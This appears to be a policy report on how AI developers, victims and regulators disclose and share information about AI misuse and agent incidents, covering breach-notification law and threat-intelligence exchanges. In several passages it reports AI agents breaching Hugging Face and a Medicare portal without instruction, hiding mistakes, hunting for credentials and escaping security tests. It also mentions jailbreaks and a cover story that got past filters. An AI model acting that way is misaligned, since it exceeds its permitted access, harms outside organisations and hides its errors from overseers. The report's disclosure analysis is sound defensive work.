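| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19, 8 days after the start | By July 21, 2 days later | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12, up to 54 days later | September 10, at least 29 days later | September 24, 14 days later |
| Three companies breached by Gemini | May | Late July, 2 to 3 months later | No date reported | September 18, about 7 weeks after Google knew |
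| Philadelphia police tip | July | Late September, about 2 months later | Early October, within about 2 weeks | By October 9 |

In cases where all the dates are available, developers took longer to find the incident than to report it. The Philadelphia police complained of a delay of about two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic noticed the tip. A rule requiring developers to notify victims within three days of discovery would have cut the wait in the Medicare case only from 83 days to about 57. To cut it much further, OpenAI would have had to look through its logs sooner.

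Hugging Face heard fastest, but mostly because it had already caught the intruder and said so in public. Services Australia, the Australian agency that runs the portal, had noticed nothing. OpenAI's warning went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours before anyone saw it during a daily check. Staff confirmed the flaw on September 15, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. OpenAI apologised later that month and, according to Fischer and Presta, admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. If a national agency with a round-the-clock security centre can miss such an email, a haulage company with a general enquiries address has little chance of catching it, so a developer that wants to warn a victim needs to reach a person.

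The last two weeks of silence in the Medicare case are easier to defend. Services Australia needed time to check and repair the portal, and government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese eventually made the breach public himself (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

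### OpenAI's disclosure targets

On September 16, OpenAI published a procedure for disclosing its models' misbehaviour, together with six new cases. These mostly concerned conduct such as hiding mistakes, looking for login keys without permission and uploading files to public websites. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how it works. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks:

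- A case that is ready for disclosure should become public within six business days.
- A case that needs a minor investigation should become public within 12 business days.
- A case that needs a larger investigation takes longer.

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but it may delay the details because of security, legal or responsible-disclosure obligations. Employees can appeal to senior leadership if their managers decide against disclosure.

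Under the 12-day target, counting from August 12, OpenAI would have had to disclose the Medicare breach publicly by August 28, nearly two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But the slowest track generally covers complex cases that involve third parties, and the Medicare breach was one of those. The firm deadlines therefore apply mainly to misbehaviour that stays inside OpenAI or has little effect on outsiders, while the cases that victims most need to hear about get more time. The extra time makes some sense, since an outside organisation may need to fix a vulnerability before the news breaks. A short deadline for telling the victim privately would reduce the problem, but Fried and Sabin mention none.

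The procedure also does little for victims of misuse. According to Wheatley, it covers "misalignment", which OpenAI defines as a model's goals or actions diverging from human intentions and values. An agent that helps a thief may be doing what its user intends. Theft arguably conflicts with human values, but OpenAI is unlikely to have meant the procedure to cover it for that reason, since every ban for fraud would then call for disclosure.

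It is unclear whether any developer has set itself a deadline for disclosing misuse. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios in September that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. Anthropic has often published cases months after the bans, so any private deadlines companies have for misuse must be long. In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI offered to work with Australia on how developers and governments should disclose AI cyber behaviour, "whether malicious or unintentional". So far this is only an offer, but it would include misuse.

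### When the attacker can read the report

These cases differ from misuse mainly because a misuser can read what the developer publishes. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had carried it out, so a detailed report could not help that model repeat the breach. The man who robbed the haulage company is still free, and he could learn from a similar report which of his accounts the developer had connected and which part of his cover story to rewrite.

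This justifies holding back some details, but Hugging Face's behaviour suggests that it does little to justify months of silence. When Hugging Face published its notice on July 16, it believed it was dealing with a hostile attacker. By then it had closed the flaws, removed the intruder and replaced the stolen credentials. The notice described the break-in in general terms and left out the indicators of compromise that Hugging Face had extracted. An attacker who has just lost access already knows he has been found, so he learns little from such a notice. However, Hugging Face is an unusual victim, because its own staff could analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions and its chief executive is a vocal supporter of openness. The haulage company would depend on its response firm for the analysis and on counsel for permission to publish it.

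OpenAI's August report is harder to imitate in a misuse case. It quotes agents' reasoning and messages at length, and the closest equivalent would be to quote the man's prompts, including the cover story that worked. Other developers could use the exact wording to test their filters, but another extortionist could use it to get past them.

Naming the culprit is also riskier in a misuse case. OpenAI was accusing itself and had the records to be sure it was responsible, but a developer that publicly blames a customer could be blaming someone whose key was stolen. Hugging Face had also identified itself as the victim before OpenAI's statement. A developer that described the break-in at the haulage company in the same detail would expose that company without its consent.

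These objections don't apply to most of the dates in the table. For each misuse case, a developer could publish the month the activity began, how many days it took to notice, and how many more it took to warn the victim. Anthropic published none of these figures for the extortionists with the stolen key. An attacker would gain almost nothing from them a few months later. A haulier or an insurer could use them to judge whether a developer's warning is likely to arrive in time.

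## Breach-notification law

In 2026, AI developers largely decided for themselves what to publish about their agents. A company that loses personal data has less choice, because every US state and the EU require it to tell someone. The letter about payroll data is the only disclosure the law has forced the haulage company to make.

### The six parts of a duty to notify

A breach-notification law specifies which events trigger the duty to notify, the deadline, and who must be told, such as the affected people or an authority. It usually lists what the notice must contain, and it may limit how regulators and opponents in court can use the notice. Most such laws also set a penalty for failing to notify.

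California's 2003 breach-notification law was the first in the United States. The EU's equivalent is part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to report serious cyber incidents to investors under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require incident reports to CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 includes a reporting requirement for ransom payments.

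| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Contents | Later use | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2003 version | Theft of unencrypted data, such as a name with a Social Security number | No unreasonable delay | Affected residents | Unspecified | No limits | Lawsuits by injured customers |
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | Breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours for the authority, no undue delay for individuals | Data-protection authority, plus affected people if the risk is high | Nature of the breach, rough numbers, likely consequences, remedies | No general limits | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
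| SEC, Item 1.05 | Incident that the company judges material to investors | Four business days after that judgement | The public | Nature, scope, timing and impact | No general limits | SEC enforcement, investor lawsuits |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Substantial incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a payment | CISA | Attack methods, weaknesses exploited, defences in place | Not evidence in court, and mostly off limits to regulators | Subpoena, then a court order |
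| Australia, 2024 Act | Ransom or extortion payment | 72 hours | Home Affairs department and the Australian Signals Directorate | The attack, the demand, the payment, the negotiations | Listed purposes only, mostly inadmissible against the payer | 60 penalty units (A$19,800 when the duty began) |

The deadlines start at different moments, so they are less alike than they look. The GDPR's 72 hours begin when the company becomes aware of the breach. The SEC's four days begin only when the company decides that the incident is material. It must decide without unreasonable delay, but working out the cost could take weeks. Australia's deadline runs from the payment, so there is little room to dispute when it starts.

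The use of a breach notice depends largely on who receives it. Someone whose bank details were stolen needs to know which details, but has little use for the intruder's IP address. CISA could use that address, and CIRCIA requires the agency to conceal the victim's identity when it shares such information. The SEC's rule serves investors, so it lets companies leave out technical details that would hamper their response to the incident. The US Attorney General can also delay an investor notice that would endanger national security or public safety.

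How a report can be used later matters most to breach counsel, who avoid written findings because those findings may end up in court. Under CIRCIA, nobody suing the victim can obtain the report or any draft written solely to prepare it, and governments generally can't use information they get only from the report to punish the company. The other side can still obtain server logs and other underlying facts. A company that ignores the duty to report until CISA sends a subpoena loses the protection, which gives counsel a reason to report on time. Australia's Act likewise stops officials from using a payment report to enforce most other laws against the company that filed it, though not criminal law. Under a similar limit that Germany has added to the GDPR, authorities need a company's consent to use its breach notice in proceedings to fine it.

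### What the haulage company would have to tell

If the haulier's 400 employees all lived in California, each would get a letter. Since 2012, California has also required that a copy go to its attorney general, but only when a breach affects more than 500 residents. The attorney general would therefore not get a copy unless the payroll files included enough former staff to pass that threshold.

A Spanish or German haulier would have had to notify its data-protection authority within three days. An Australian haulier with a turnover above A$3 million would have had to report the ransom and what it knew about the attack. The SEC's rule would not apply anywhere, because the company has no public shareholders.

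The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) might one day apply to a haulier with 400 employees. Transport counts as critical infrastructure, and CISA's 2024 draft rule covered companies in critical infrastructure sectors that exceeded federal small-business size limits. For road freight, the limit was about $34 million in annual revenue, which a haulier of that size could well exceed. The final rule may set a different threshold.

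### Where the laws stood in late 2026

Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but companies still don't have to comply with it. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule, then missed the September 2026 target reported in Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still pending on November 10. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

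Many companies that commented on the draft rule wanted it to cover fewer organisations and fit better with other federal rules. CISA held more meetings with them in June, which Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, see as a sign of changes in the final version. A narrower rule would be cheaper to comply with, but it would probably exclude companies such as mid-sized hauliers.

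California has required breach-notification letters to include a section headed "What Happened" since 2016, and since January 2026 companies have generally had 30 days from discovering a breach to send them. Australia's duty to report ransom payments took effect on May 30, 2025. The government focused on educating companies for the rest of that year and moved to enforcement in 2026.

There is pressure to loosen both the SEC's and the GDPR's notification rules. American banking groups petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to repeal Item 1.05. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's deadline to 96 hours and requiring organizations to notify the authority only when a breach creates a high risk. The longer deadline would do little harm to shared knowledge, but the higher threshold would do more because organizations would no longer have to report the minor breaches that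 most resemble near misses.

### Whether notification reduces harm

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, produced the best-known estimate of these laws' effect on identity theft. American states adopted their laws in different years, so the researchers could compare identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission between states with a law and states still without one. Using data from 2002 to 2009, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. They found no sign that the effect grew as the laws got older.

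The effect on all identity theft would be smaller. Breaches caused at most about 35% of the thefts whose cause was known, so a 6.1% fall in those thefts would reduce the total by about 2%. But a letter about a breach may prompt people to check their accounts and report fraud they would have missed, which would hide part of any real fall in theft.

Later work has not produced agreement on whether the laws work. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question "far from settled" and quotes Telang himself on how little evidence there is either way. Kesari (2024) found that the effect depends on who must be notified. Basic duties to tell consumers had small effects, while also requiring notice to a state regulator reduced identity-theft reports by about 10%. Kesari therefore doubts that a federal law copying the basic state rules would add much.

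All of this evidence concerns harm to the people whose data leaked. A law could reduce identity theft by getting people to freeze their credit, even if no company learned how the intruder got in. For companies to learn that, the notices have to describe the method, and most no longer do.

### What the notices leave out

The Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit, tracks whether breach notices give the attack vector, meaning how the attacker got in or what kind of attack it was. Nearly all notices did in 2020, according to Digital Transactions' *2026 May Become an Ominous Year for ID Theft* (2026), and 93% did in 2021, according to HIPAA Journal (2026). The share had fallen to 31% by the first half of 2025, based on figures in the center's *H1 2025 Data Breach Analysis* (2025). It was 24% in the first half of 2026, the lowest on record, according to the center's *Malicious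 Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026).

The centre counted 1,803 breaches in those six months, about 70% of them cyberattacks. It had to file 972 of the cyberattacks, more than three-quarters, under "not specified".

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a second non-profit, could not determine the cause of 34% of breaches in the same period, up from 23% in 2022 (*2026 Midyear Data Breach Report*, 2026). This looks much better than the first non-profit's figure, mostly because Privacy Rights Clearinghouse accepts "hacking" as a cause. If the haulage company wrote only that an unauthorised person had entered its systems, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse would probably count the cause as known and the first non-profit would not. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found a specific attack method in only 17% of the letters available for 2025.

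Part of the decline comes from the way states publish notices. Of the 36 states that require a report to an agency, only 21 make the reports public, and more of them now post a summary table without the letter. But even among breaches whose full letter is public, the share left unexplained has more than doubled since 2022, so companies or their lawyers are evidently writing less. The timing fits the move away from written reports after Capital One lost its privilege dispute in 2020, though neither organisation tested that explanation.

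Notices are also slow. In Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's data for 2025, the most common gap between a breach and its notification was 91 to 180 days. *On April 2, the AEPD learned of the leak* (apd.cat, 2026) describes how Spain's data-protection authority, which itself enforces the GDPR, sent personal documents to the wrong person. It learned of the mistake the same day but took more than five months to make the official notification, which is normally due within 72 hours under the GDPR.

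Breach notices are a better way to count attacks than press reports, but still a poor one. The Identity Theft Resource Center recorded 4% more breaches in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while Privacy Rights Clearinghouse recorded 10% fewer. Both organizations' totals for people affected depend heavily on one break-in, at Instructure, whose Canvas software serves more than 8,000 schools and other institutions. It entered the public record as 15 filings from four states. Two of these gave counts, totaling about 18,400 people. The widely reported figure of 275 million came from the attackers and entered the record because a Wisconsin listing repeated it.

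### Why a company might ignore the duty

If a company doesn't report a breach to an authority, the authority may never find out about it. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, use a mathematical model to work out when a company would obey a legal duty to report breaches.

Laube and Böhme's model has two companies with connected systems, so a break-in at one can spread to the other. They assume a company notices a break-in 80% of the time, roughly how often the best detection systems caught attacks in one test. If it notices, it can tell the authority, which can use the report to protect the other company.

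Reporting creates paperwork for the company and may hurt its reputation. The other company gets all the benefit, so without enforcement, a company that cares only about its own costs will never report. The companies in Gordon and colleagues' analysis stopped sharing for much the same reason.

The authority can respond by auditing a share, a, of the companies that reported nothing, and imposing a penalty, S, on any that turns out to have had a break-in. An exposed company also suffers the cost of disclosure, so silence costs it a × (D + S) on average. Reporting costs D. A company will therefore report only if

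a ≥ D / (D + S).

If disclosure would cost the haulage company $100,000 and the penalty is also $100,000, the authority would have to audit half of all companies that report no breach. Laube and Böhme point out that Germany had 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees in 2012, so a law covering all of them would need over 40,000 audits. With a penalty of $900,000, auditing one company in ten would be enough.

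Big penalties are a problem because an auditor can't tell a company that hid a break-in from one that never noticed it. At the lower penalty, a company that didn't notice a break-in has a 50% chance of losing $200,000. At the higher one, it has a 10% chance of losing $1 million. The average loss is $100,000 either way, but the higher penalty concentrates the harm on fewer companies, and a small haulier might not survive a $1 million loss.

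The duty to report costs more than it saves when disclosure is expensive, companies miss many break-ins, break-ins rarely spread, or the authority makes poor use of what it learns. Because a fifth of break-ins go unnoticed and unreported, an authority that was 50% effective would reduce the spread between companies by 40%, and one that was 20% effective would reduce it by 16%. If the gain is too small to justify the audits, the authority's best choice in the model is to do none, and then nobody reports. Laube and Böhme know of no evidence that authorities are good at turning reports into useful advice.

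The model underestimates how often companies report breaches. It predicts no reports without audits, yet American agencies published 5,429 breach filings in the first half of 2026, and no state inspects close to half of its companies. Criminals often post stolen files, employees talk, and letters to customers reach journalists, so some breaches come to light without an audit. The prediction is more plausible for a break-in that nobody outside the company has heard about.

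In a companion model, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), Laube and Böhme find that a reporting duty can also lead companies to spend too much on detecting break-ins and too little on preventing them, because a company that misses a break-in risks a penalty.

Australia requires companies to report ransom payments, which largely avoids the problem of companies not knowing they have something to report. A company can overlook an intruder for months, but it or its insurer normally knows when it has paid a ransom. A stiff penalty for hiding a payment would therefore rarely punish an innocent company. The drawback is that the authority hears nothing from victims who refuse to pay.

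### When the attacker uses AI

An attacker's use of AI does not by itself trigger any of the five laws, which apply when there is lost data, harm to a company's operations or investors, or a payment. A victim that knows an AI agent was involved can still mention it, and at least one did in 2026.

On September 14, the Spanish data-protection authority published *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, a post by Francisco Pérez Bes about the first breach notice it had received of an attack reportedly carried out by an AI agent. According to the notice, the agent looked for weaknesses in generic files and logged in. It then searched the application for further flaws by itself, and the ones it found let it open invoices and alter personal data. The post describes the model behind the agent only as a well-known one.

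The incident was misuse, if the victim's account is right. The authority writes that a third party appears to have used the agent as a tool. In the Hugging Face breach two months earlier, by contrast, nobody had told OpenAI's models to attack. News coverage made the two easy to confuse. Markovic (2026) put the agent's autonomy in the headline, *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*, but the agent was autonomous only in how it carried out the attack. *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado* (Vázquez Paredes, 2026) gives more weight to the authority's view that AI makes familiar techniques faster and easier to scale but doesn't create new threats.

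Everything the authority knew came from the victim's notice, which it had not yet analysed, and it says that one case can't establish a trend. The case is also "first" only among those in which the victim recognised and mentioned the use of AI. Other Spanish companies may have reported AI-assisted break-ins without knowing that AI was involved.

Laube and Böhme's model suggests why it would work badly to penalise victims for failing to report whether an attacker used AI. A haulier that noticed 80% of break-ins and recognised AI in a quarter of those (an invented figure) could report it in only 20% of cases. With the same half-effective authority, warnings that depended on knowing about the AI would then reduce the spread by 10% instead of 40%. Audits would not help much either. The model assumes that an audit finds every break-in, but an auditor at the haulage company would have no better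 evidence of an AI agent than the response firm had. The authority might not get the response firm's analysis, because counsel could claim privilege over it.

An optional question about AI would add little work and penalise nobody. CISA had a chance to add one in November 2026, when it expanded the form that organisations use to report incidents voluntarily. Mascellino lists new questions about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insiders, but none about AI. The form describes attacks using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, which has an entry for attackers who obtain AI tools. A victim who knew that the attacker had used an AI agent could therefore record it, though few would think to look for the entry. A question with the options "yes", "no" and "don't know", and space to explain the answer, would produce more usable answers, and officials could estimate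 how much they were missing from the share of "don't know" responses.

Even a perfect notification form would cover only some kinds of misuse. When a clerk sends money to a criminal who has cloned the director's voice, the company may have lost no data. The 25,000 people who talked to invented partners on the Chinese dating apps gave away their own information, so there was no break-in to report. The laws also generally don't cover near misses, such as an attack stopped by a second login code.

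The developer could report the use of AI more reliably than the victim could. But in the haulage case, nobody broke into the developer's systems and it paid no ransom, so under all five laws it could ban the man on the Tuesday without telling anyone.

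## Sharing of threat intelligence

The developer in the haulage case could still warn others voluntarily, as security staff have long done after ordinary break-ins. Companies in the same industry pool technical traces of attacks through an information sharing and analysis centre, usually a non-profit funded by its members. Members' security systems can often act on a new trace within minutes.

### One address on its way to other hauliers

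Suppose the response firm finds that every suspicious login to the haulage company's gateway came from one rented server. Suppose also that counsel, unlike many breach lawyers, agrees to release the server's network address. The company sends the address to its industry's sharing centre, with the dates and a note that the intruder used an old password.

An analyst at the centre removes the company's name and checks who else uses the address, because blocking one that belongs to a large cloud service might cut members off from their own suppliers. The analyst then writes a record in STIX, a standard machine-readable format for describing threats. The record contains the address as a search pattern and the date from which it applies. It can also include an expiry date, a confidence score and links to related records. The centre puts the record on a server that uses TAXII, a companion standard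 for exchanging such records, and members' systems collect it automatically.

A colour label shows how far recipients may share a record. The labels come from the Traffic Light Protocol, maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams.

| Label | Who may have the information | Example from the haulage case |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals taking part in the exchange | The victim's name |
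| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | A weakness the victim hasn't fixed yet |
| AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need it | The server's address while police are watching it |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | The address once the police have finished |
| CLEAR | Anyone | Advice to require a second login code |

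These labels are a convention with no legal force. A member who posts an AMBER address on social media may not break any law, but other members will probably stop trusting that member with anything sensitive.

When a second haulier's system receives the address, it can block connections from the server and search old logs for earlier ones. If it finds an earlier login, the haulier has discovered an intruder it didn't know about. The haulier can report the match to the centre, which then knows of two victims. A haulier with no security staff probably has no system to receive the record, and benefits only if the company that runs its network is a member.

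The centre can also forward the record to the American government. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes Automated Indicator Sharing, a voluntary programme run by the cybersecurity agency CISA. Participants sign an agreement and connect their own servers, which then exchange indicators automatically. Most indicators come from government agencies, which sometimes find them in classified operations.

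### What the 2015 Act protects

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in 2015 to remove some of the legal reasons companies had for not sharing information about cyber threats. Companies that share threat information under the Act are protected from liability for sharing it and from antitrust claims if they exchange it with competitors, and what they share is exempt from federal and state public-records laws. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) adds that regulators can't use the information in proceedings against the company that shared it, and that protection from lawsuits is strongest for information sent through designated Homeland Security channels.

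Breach counsel would still find gaps in the Act's protection. It shields the haulage company from a lawsuit over sharing the address, but not from one over the break-in. According to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, the Act also guards against losing legal privilege, but the statute provides this only for information given to the federal government. The company could still lose privilege by sending a detailed summary to an industry's sharing centre, much as the medical debt collector did by giving outsiders a shortened analysis. A network address alone is safer to share because, as a fact, it was never privileged.

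The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was in force in the first week of December 2026 but was due to expire on December 11, a deadline set by a stopgap spending bill (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Its original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for months at a time. It lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes the February renewal as retroactive to the original expiry date, but a lawyer deciding in October 2025 whether to release an address could not have counted on that.

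The dispute over renewing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act is mostly about online speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that a long renewal has support in both parties, but Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant Senate committee, wants it to include a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Senator Gary Peters has accused him of confusing the Act with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the same initials. Starks's *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026) reported in November that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act for ten years, while the Senate version would not.

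### How well sharing has worked

The lapses provided limited evidence of how much the Act matters. The Congressional Research Service had warned that private exchanges of threat information might collapse without it. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share such information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations that were not yet sharing much. His members already had agreements and habits in place, so they were among the least likely to stop. Victims of AI misuse would often be new to sharing, so his concern about organisations that share little is more relevant to them.

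Legal protection does not guarantee that anyone will share. The Homeland Security inspector general's 2024 audit of Automated Indicator Sharing found that the number of indicators shared through the government programme fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, when the Act was fully in force. This was mainly because the programme depended heavily on one federal agency, which stopped contributing over security concerns about moving data out of its own system. CISA also had no strategy for recruiting and keeping participants. CNAS credits the Act with clear improvements in American cyber defence, and it may be right about exchanges between companies, which the audit didn't measure.

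GAO, Congress's auditor, reports that CISA has improved its unclassified sharing platform to address problems with data quality and timeliness.

Paid threat intelligence is also far from complete. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared the indicators sold by two leading vendors and found almost no overlap between them or with four large free feeds. To check whether the vendors were simply watching different criminals, the researchers also compared their indicators for 22 groups that both claimed to track. The average overlap was still only 2.5% to 4%. When an indicator appeared in both vendors' feeds, the second vendor typically had it about a month after the first.

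Capture-recapture reasoning suggests that each vendor might have seen only a few per cent of the traces these groups left. The true share could be higher, because vendors with customers in different places would overlap little even if each covered its own area well. Still, a haulier that bought one vendor's feed and found no match in its logs would have learned very little.

Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid threat intelligence. These professionals were less troubled by poor coverage than the researchers had expected, and cared more about saving their analysts' time. Security teams that receive shared data on AI misuse could have the same preference. A small team sent 500 unexplained prompts a day would probably ignore them, however complete the collection was.

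### Why AI misuse fits this system badly

A sharing centre could easily distribute the address of the man's server, but it would have more trouble with what the developer knows, starting with the man's prompts. The prompts probably name the haulage company, and some may contain employees' payroll details that the agent read from stolen files. The 2015 Act requires companies to remove personal information before sharing, which takes seconds for an address but much longer for the man's weekend of conversation with the agent.

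Prompts are also hard for software to match. STIX 2.1, the 2021 version of the format, has standard entries for network addresses, files, emails and user accounts, but none for prompts, so the man's cover story would have to go in a free-text note or a custom field. A firewall can match an address exactly, but the man can reword his story in a minute, so a recipient needs a filter that recognises its meaning. Other AI developers are the organisations most likely to have one, and the wording is nearly useless to other hauliers.

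Information about the account is commercially sensitive. To explain why the man's account looked suspicious, the developer might have to tell a competitor how it monitors its customers. Because he used a stolen key, a careless warning could also lead several developers to cut off the key's rightful owner.

Details of failed safeguards are more dangerous to share than addresses, because another extortionist could reuse the cover story that worked. A threat warning is ordinarily more useful the more people receive it. But each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, so that rule holds only for a general description of the trick.

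The legal protection is uncertain too. The Act covers information about threats to the security of computer systems and their data, and excludes conduct that only breaches a consumer service's terms. The haulage break-in clearly qualifies. The man's cover story arguably does, since the Act covers methods of defeating security controls. But the Chinese studio behind the invented dating profiles deceived people without breaking into anything, so a developer that warned a rival about it probably could not rely on the Act. Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what companies need for AI, but that the law should mention newer problems such as distillation attacks.

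GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that several experts called insufficient data sharing a key challenge, and lists better sharing among 16 policy options. According to Bureaucracy Times, the experts also thought uncertainty about liability was a major reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools.

One of GAO's examples is a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign in early 2026. The attacker broke into devices that had stolen or weak passwords and no second login step. Each AI provider would have seen only part of the campaign. A warning from one provider could have helped the others recognise the rest, but an industry's sharing centre has no obvious way to deliver it.

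### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Six large developers have built a private channel for some of this information. In March 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a voluntary agreement through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum set up legal and technical arrangements to protect members' trade secrets and keep the exchange within antitrust law. It deliberately limits the agreement to three kinds of information, so that warnings go to the teams that can fix the problem:

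- vulnerabilities in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, including the attackers and their technical traces
- capabilities of concern, meaning a model's ability to help cause large-scale harm, for example through biological weapons or hacking

The man's cover story would fit the first category. His server address might fit the second, because he got access with a stolen key. If he had paid for an account in his own name and made only harmless-looking requests, it is less clear whether any category would apply. The second category covers threats to AI models, but most AI misuse targets someone else. Fraud and domestic surveillance also fit poorly, since neither is among the Forum's examples of dangerous capabilities.

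Members may use what they receive for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security. For example, they can turn a rival's report of a jailbreak into artificial training examples that teach their own model to resist it, or use traces of an attacker to improve detection. These limits make it safer to be candid, because a competitor can't use the admission in a sales pitch. But none of the nine purposes explicitly covers warning a victim. A member that learned from another developer's tip that someone was attacking the haulage company would have to justify calling the company under a purpose such as threat detection.

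The Forum calls the results of the first year promising and says that sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It gives no examples or figures, so outsiders can't tell how many warnings members exchanged or whether any of them stopped an attack. A separate case suggests that such warnings can work. OpenAI's tip about repeat offenders led Anthropic to the political campaign in Kenya, whichever channel it came through. But one success doesn't show how often members share warnings or how much they hold back.

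In May 2026, the Forum said it was working to bring in other leading developers and exploring what it could share with governments.

### A proposal with deadlines

On August 4, 2026, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on a proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, including Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat, wrote the draft. The exchange would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures, and publish advice and reusable tests.

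The alliance was responding to AI agents that acted without instructions, above all those that had escaped from security tests that summer. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that members would have to disclose cases in which an AI system gets into someone else's system without permission or exposes confidential information. The draft adds that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". Read literally, the rule would cover the haulage case, in which an AI agent broke into the company's network on a criminal's instructions. It would probably not cover a scam run with a cloned voice.

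The deadlines, as Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe them, are:

- notice to affected organisations as soon as possible, and to customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of data
- a confidential report to the exchange within four business days
- a preliminary public report within 30 days, where security and legal constraints allow
- an update on repairs within 90 days

If the developer in the haulage case belonged to SAFE and counted the deadline from the Tuesday, it would have to call the company at once and file its report by the following Monday. This could be much faster than current practice. On the same timetable, OpenAI would have filed a confidential report on the Medicare breach, an uninstructed action, by August 18, more than three weeks before it emailed the Australian agency.

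Members would also have to preserve prompts and records of the agent's actions and permissions. This would partly solve the problem that the haulage company's lawyer doesn't know which developer to ask to keep the logs.

Lawyers who advise on breaches would still tell many companies not to join SAFE. Axios notes that it offers no formal safe harbour, so a report written within four business days, including any early mistakes, could become evidence in a lawsuit. Government agencies could also attend as observers. An Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but at that point companies were being asked only to support an idea, not to share embarrassing records.

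The larger weakness is that the Open Secure AI Alliance lacks two companies that hold the prompts in many of the best-documented misuse cases. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to it. The alliance joined the Linux Foundation on September 14 (Linux Foundation, 2026). Its *AI security has to be built in the open* still presents SAFE as a request for comments, so there are no SAFE reports to learn from yet.

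### Plans that involve the government

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the Department of Homeland Security to create an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, which would warn operators of critical infrastructure about AI-related threats. The department's progress is unclear. On November 12, 2026, a federal AI task force was still discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

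A sharing centre of that kind mostly handles information that companies are free to exchange. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat fusion centre, where government and company analysts would combine what they know, including secrets. The argument starts from a confrontation in June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over a jailbreak that the company called narrow. Access returned at the end of the month. According to Hersman, both sides improvised the rules because they lacked shared facts and agreed procedures.

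Hersman's case is strongest for biological misuse. Hacking is common, and companies and officials already have channels for discussing it. But biological attacks are rare, and much of what governments know about who is seeking biological weapons is classified. A developer that sees a researcher asking how to make a virus spread more easily may not know whether an intelligence agency is already worried about that researcher's institute, and the agency can't see the prompts.

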